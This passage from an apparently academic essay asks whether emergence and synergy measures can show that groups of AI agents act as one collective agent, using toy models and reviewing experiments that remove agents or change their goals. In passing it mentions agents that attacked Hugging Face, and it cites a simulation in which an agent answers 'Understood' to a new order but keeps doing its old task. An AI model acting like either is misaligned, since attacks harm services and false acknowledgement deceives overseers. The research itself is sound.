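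Moltbook's logs contain thousands of separate threads, which makes them closer to repeated runs than the logs from the Hugging Face incident. An analyst could use them to estimate transfer entropy between agents that often interact, or the O-information of small groups that appear together in many threads. But public logs don't show what each agent read, what its operator told it or what it remembered, so an analyst would struggle to rule out common causes.

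Experiments would be easier than in the Hugging Face case. Researchers could register their own agents and randomly vary what those agents post, much as biologists use a robotic fish to test how a school responds. If other agents' behavior differed with the random choice, the researchers would know that their posts had caused it.

None of these findings about Moltbook comes from a measure of emergence or goal-directedness. Measuring goal-directedness would also require a candidate goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an obvious one, but Moltbook's users discuss thousands of subjects and have no evident shared goal. Any goal an analyst proposed for them would have to predict new posts, not just fit past ones.

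## Does a high emergence score show collective agency?

A high emergence score doesn't imply that the agents share a goal, and a group that pursues a goal together can score zero. A clearly positive $\Psi$ for the messages from Moltbook or from the Hugging Face attack, even after correcting for bias and shared causes, would therefore not show that the agents had become one agent.

### High scores without a goal

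PARITY has a $\Psi$ of 1 bit, the most that an even-or-odd macro variable can reach. But the group has no goal, since it doesn't restore its sum when someone flips a value.

A small change to the rule produces a group that scores just as high but fails at a task. Two agents toss coins, but their sum must alternate between even and odd. Whether the current sum is even or odd then perfectly predicts whether the next one will be, and neither agent's value alone helps, so $\Psi$ is again 1 bit. If the agents are supposed to keep their sum even, they fail every other round. Something similar may have happened in Riedl's guessing game, where Riedl and Rosas report that agents with the plain prompt showed strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment.

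Riedl and Rosas also discuss an experiment in which people answered questions alone and with an AI model. People did better with the AI even on questions it couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. Riedl and Rosas count this gain as synergy, although they conclude that only the people adapted.

### A goal-seeking team that scores zero

Ten guards who close their gates on a captain's order act as one, and an outsider can predict their actions from the captain's goal. The guards all carry the same information, as in COPYING, so they have no synergy. Riedl and Rosas call such redundancy "integration-as-oneness" and call synergy "integration-as-cooperation". A defender of the measures could reply that the captain is the only agent here, so a low score is correct.

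This reply doesn't work for a group without a leader. In a new two-agent group, SEEKING, a target of "even" or "odd" is set at random before each round. One agent, chosen at random, tosses a coin to set its value. The other sees the result and shows whichever value makes the sum meet the target. SEEKING never misses a target, even when an experimenter holds one agent's value fixed, because the other agent then always moves second.

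In the table, all four groups face the same random targets, but only SEEKING responds to them. The scores come from the later rounds of many runs with random starts. The macro variable for $\Psi$ is the shared value in COPYING and whether the sum is even or odd in the other groups.

| Measure | INDEPENDENT | COPYING | PARITY | SEEKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between the agents in one round | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
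| Transfer entropy in either direction | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Redundancy about the next pair | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Synergy about the next pair | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| O-information, including the next pair | 0 bits | 1 bit | −1 bit | 0 bits |
| Gain in effective information from merging states | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Gain in effectiveness from merging states | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
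| $\Psi$ | 0 bits | −1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Individuality of the pair, $A^*$ | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| MEG for an even sum | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| MEG for meeting the target | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Targets met with one agent held fixed | Half | Half | Half | All |

$\Psi$ picks out PARITY, mutual information picks out COPYING, and only the last two rows pick out SEEKING. Tests of consistent choice don't apply, because none of these groups chooses among goods or ranked options.

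An observer without a record of the targets could not distinguish SEEKING from two agents tossing coins. Its present pair carries no information about the next, because the group can reach its target equally well from any pair. Other goal-seekers share this property to some degree. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) describes goal-directed behaviour as bringing a large number of possible starting states to the same end. The better a group does this, the less its starting state affects where it ends up, but many of the measures in the table depend on how much information the present state carries about the next.

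SEEKING isn't a clear case of a collective agent either, since two separate agents that both wanted to meet the target could behave the same way. But the one-agent description predicts the pair's values just as well, and the analyst can use it without knowing who moved first.

### Synergy about the right outcome

Riedl and Rosas could reply that most of the table leaves out what matters to the task. They require synergy about task-relevant outcomes, and SEEKING's task depends on the target. Its two agents' values reveal the target only when combined, so SEEKING has 1 bit of synergy about the target, while the other three groups have none. The best argument for the measures is that, with the right variable, synergy identifies the goal-seeking group without requiring the analyst to search through utility functions or assume that anyone is rational.

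However, the analyst needs to know which variable to measure, which is close to already knowing the goal. Suppose the target is always even and the analyst measures success instead. SEEKING always succeeds, and a constant outcome carries no information, so its synergy is 0. In INDEPENDENT, two agents toss coins and succeed half the time. Telling whether they succeeded requires both values, so their synergy is 1 bit. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to show that synergy comes from interaction. Shuffling the data would expose this false positive, but only if the analyst recalculates success for every shuffled copy.

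Even synergy about the target doesn't show that a group can adjust. The pair that used an unrecorded coin toss to match a signal would produce recordings statistically identical to SEEKING's, but it would miss half its targets if one agent were held fixed.

Riedl and Rosas also rank claims by the strength of their evidence. A researcher can detect synergy, localise it in particular members, identify its causes, control it, or use it to predict something new. They credit Riedl's experiment with the first four, citing the randomly assigned prompts as evidence about causes and the theory-of-mind prompt as a means of control. For prediction, they offer only the conjecture that reasoning about others' minds promotes synergy within models, among agents, and between people and AI. They recommend testing each analysis on simple cases with known answers.

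This ranking would make claims about emergence easier to compare, but it ranks evidence of synergy, not of goals. PARITY has no goal, yet it would satisfy every level. A programmer could detect its synergy, trace it to the pair, remove it by letting the agents toss freely, restore it at will, and predict whether the next sum will be even.

### Selfhood, structure and representation

Pigozzi and Levin go further and treat causal emergence as a measure of "selfhood" or agent integration. In their analogy, ants from one colony would have higher causal emergence than ants from several, because ants from the same colony coordinate through pheromones. They also cite evidence that the measure is lower in brain-injured patients with reduced awareness, and that it rises in simulated gene networks after Pavlovian conditioning.

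These findings suggest the measure tracks how well the parts of an organism work together. They don't show when separate organisms become one agent, because each patient was a single individual regardless of the score. The ant comparison is only an analogy, but researchers could test it by mixing ants from two colonies.

Riedl more cautiously describes synergy as a structural property of how parts relate to a whole, and warns against reading sophisticated cognition into it. Similar structures arise in very simple systems, including contagion. For example, if people repeat a rumour only after hearing it from two others, an analyst has to look at both sources together to predict who will repeat it next, even if the crowd has no goal of spreading it.

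On the behavioural view, a high emergence score is evidence of collective agency only if assuming that the group has a goal also improves predictions of its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues object that existing methods for measuring emergence don't provide a criterion for when a group is an agent. List and Pettit's account also requires internal representations, which these scores don't measure. Rajcic and Søgaard, however, argue that goals don't have to be inside an agent, and suggest that goal-directed behaviour can emerge from interaction with the environment.

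*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It contrasts a goal that a designer assigns to a machine with an organism's goal of keeping itself in existence, and argues that goal-directedness alone isn't agency in the strong sense. SEEKING would fail this standard because its targets come from outside, as would most teams of AI agents that work for a user. The standard may be reasonable as an account of life, but it is too strict for safety, because a team that finds ways around every obstacle to an assigned goal could do just as much harm as one that chose the goal itself.

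### Removing a member or moving the goal

Intervention can distinguish groups that look identical in recordings. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) reviews Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to the same state after a disturbance. A ball in a bowl also does this, so Heylighen considers only systems far from equilibrium, which need a continuing supply of energy. That condition doesn't help with AI agents, because even COPYING meets it when it runs on a computer.

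Moving the goal is a better way to exclude the ball. COPYING restores matching values after any disturbance, but when the target is "odd", its agents still match, while SEEKING changes its sum. An experimenter can also keep the goal fixed and block the route to it, since a goal-directed group should find another route if it can.

When a member is removed, the remaining members compensate only if they change what they do in a way that restores the outcome. If agent 2 of COPYING stops, the shared value survives, but agent 1 carries on as before and has not compensated for the loss.

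Averages can hide compensation. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), which proposes testing agency with random perturbations, gives an example in which a perturbation reverses a response that is otherwise a fair coin toss. Heads and tails remain equally common, so the perturbation seems to have no effect, but repeating a run with the same toss shows that it always changes the response. The same happens in SEEKING, where changing the target doesn't affect how often either agent shows 1 but always changes the second agent's value if the coin lands the same way. Researchers can check for such hidden effects by repeating runs with the same random seeds or by recording whether the group met its target.

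Compensation could also come from separate agents that each want the same result. To rule this out, the experimenter needs an obstacle that one agent would handle differently from several. Jørgensen and colleagues' coordination game is an example, because two separate agents can get stuck where a single agent would not.

### Experiments on AI groups

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) came close to testing the loss of a member. Seven language models discussed a project, such as a food delivery app, in a group chat with an eighth model that its provider had withdrawn, so every call to it produced an error notice that the others could see. The other agents reacted to the missing one 13 times, across six of the 21 baseline runs. In eight of these reactions an agent only noted the absence, in two it took over the missing agent's work, and in three it redistributed the missing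 agent's tasks.

El Kandoussi concludes that such groups have some built-in fault tolerance, but five useful reactions in 21 runs are weak support for that. The missing agent had never worked, so the group had no earlier performance to restore, and the study didn't measure the quality of the plans.

*Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) did measure performance, by removing agents one at a time from a five-agent system for directing robots. The success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.45 without the planner, and to 0.58 without the agent that tracked the surroundings. But each time, the researchers gave another agent a minimal prompt to stand in for the missing one, so the results show that the specialists mattered, but not how the rest of the team would have responded on its own.

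Other researchers have tested how whole groups respond to disruptions. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) found that larger shocks didn't always lower a group's resilience score, and that groups trained by reinforcement learning generally did better than language-model groups. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) defines this resilience as sustaining collective welfare under disruptions. But collective welfare could also recover if each member looked after itself, so a good score doesn't require a collective agent.

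*Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023) describes an experiment on simulated groups of 50 moving agents. The researchers briefly disturbed between one and 25 members and measured how far the group turned. A turn shows that the disturbance spread, but a return to the original course would be better evidence of a goal.

*When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation in which the goal can change. The paper gives the example of two agents repairing a water network when an order arrives to deliver bottled water instead. One replies "Understood" but continues the repair, while the other has lost its connection and never sees the order. Their actions look the same, but only the first could have adapted, so researchers have to record what each agent knew when it acted.

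In one comparison, Kim and colleagues made agents forward waiting notices before doing other work, and the team finished its task in all four test settings, compared with one of the four for the baseline. Each team had only one language model, working with two fixed partners, so Kim and colleagues say their results don't establish that a team can adapt by itself.

Riedl's guessing game could provide a stricter test. Suppose ten agents have reached a target of 87, with seven guessing 9 and three guessing 8. The researcher then replaces one of the agents that guessed 9 with a program that always guesses 0. The total falls to 78, and the other nine agents learn only that it is too low. Nine agents acting separately would also guess higher, so a rise in the total would be little evidence of collective agency. But if all nine always guessed the same number as each other, the total could be 81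 or 90 but not 87. To reach 87, they need to share the correction, for example with six guessing 10 and three guessing 9.

Separate agents with some randomness could also reach 87 by luck, so the researcher would need to compare the group's recovery time with that of nine simulated agents that search separately with the same amount of randomness. If the group recovers no faster, a model of separate searchers explains its recovery just as well, however high its $\Psi$ was before the replacement.
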